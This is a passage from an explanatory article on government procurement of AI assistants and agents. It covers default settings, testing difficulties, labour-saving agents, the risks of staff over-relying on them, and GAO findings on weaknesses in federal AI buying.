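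The settings didn't always stay in place after delivery either. About ten years later, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed offices after hours and found that very few of the desktop computers left on were in low-power mode. An agency that buys an assistant with memory and unprompted messages turned off would likewise have to check a year later that they were still off.

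Government buying rules probably influence the wider market less for AI products than for computers. A computer maker saves money by building one efficient model for everyone, but an AI company can give a government office a plain assistant and the public a clingy one, since the two may differ by only a few settings. OpenAI already offers teenagers a more restrained ChatGPT than adults get. Buying rules may therefore protect people who use government services without doing much for anyone else.

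AI products are also harder to test. An engineer can measure a computer's power use in sleep mode with a meter, but officials at the US standards agency told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. An agency can fairly easily check whether an assistant has a name or sends unprompted messages, but it will struggle more to show that the assistant has only as much autonomy as the task needs.

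### Agencies that want agents to save labour

Governments also have good reasons to buy more autonomy. Canada's guide says agents can save time on routine work, handle larger volumes and apply rules more consistently, and it warns against misuse and "underuse". If staff need ten minutes to check whether an application is complete, 1,000 applications take about 167 hours. An agent that did this reliably could get money to people sooner, and the extra autonomy would pass the outcome test.

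The same savings also create pressure to rely more on agents. An office that has cut its staff can't easily return to manual checks when the agent performs badly. Canada warns that employees under pressure may start treating an agent's recommendations as decisions and lose the skills they need to spot its errors. It suggests having experts occasionally do some of the work by hand and compare the results. This is good advice, but managers with a backlog will be tempted to skip it.

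In the United States, GAO reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and that the White House plans to speed up adoption further. In 2025 the president also ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable and to do more of their buying through GSA. Commercial products arrive faster, but they come with the vendor's choices about autonomy, persona and persistence. Central buying could counteract this if GSA used its size to demand better defaults for everyone, but it could also spread one vendor's defaults across the whole government.

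### Weaknesses in how agencies buy AI

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. It chose them to cover a range of uses, so they don't represent all federal purchases. Officials there and at a fifth agency said it was hard to find experts, protect data rights, contract quickly, define requirements, run tests and predict costs.

Several of these would make the benefits specification hard to enforce. The Defense Department first funded Maven, a system that analyses satellite and aerial images, without well-defined requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They are adding performance measures to later contracts. Disaster officials used an existing contract to get software for local safety plans in time, but its terms didn't let them require further testing after the award. An office in that position couldn't add a rule about approvals either.

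Some buyers did better. The Army rejected proposals that would have charged about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI licences. GSA is testing several vendors' models before committing to long contracts for USAi, a service that offers chatbots to federal agencies. It also chose to pay by usage instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expects most employees to use the service lightly. This avoids paying for idle accounts but gives the vendor a reason to want heavier use.

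The agencies weren't systematically recording what they learned from these purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. A careful buyer should make that comparison, but officials didn't write down the lessons, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons and sharing them through a common database.
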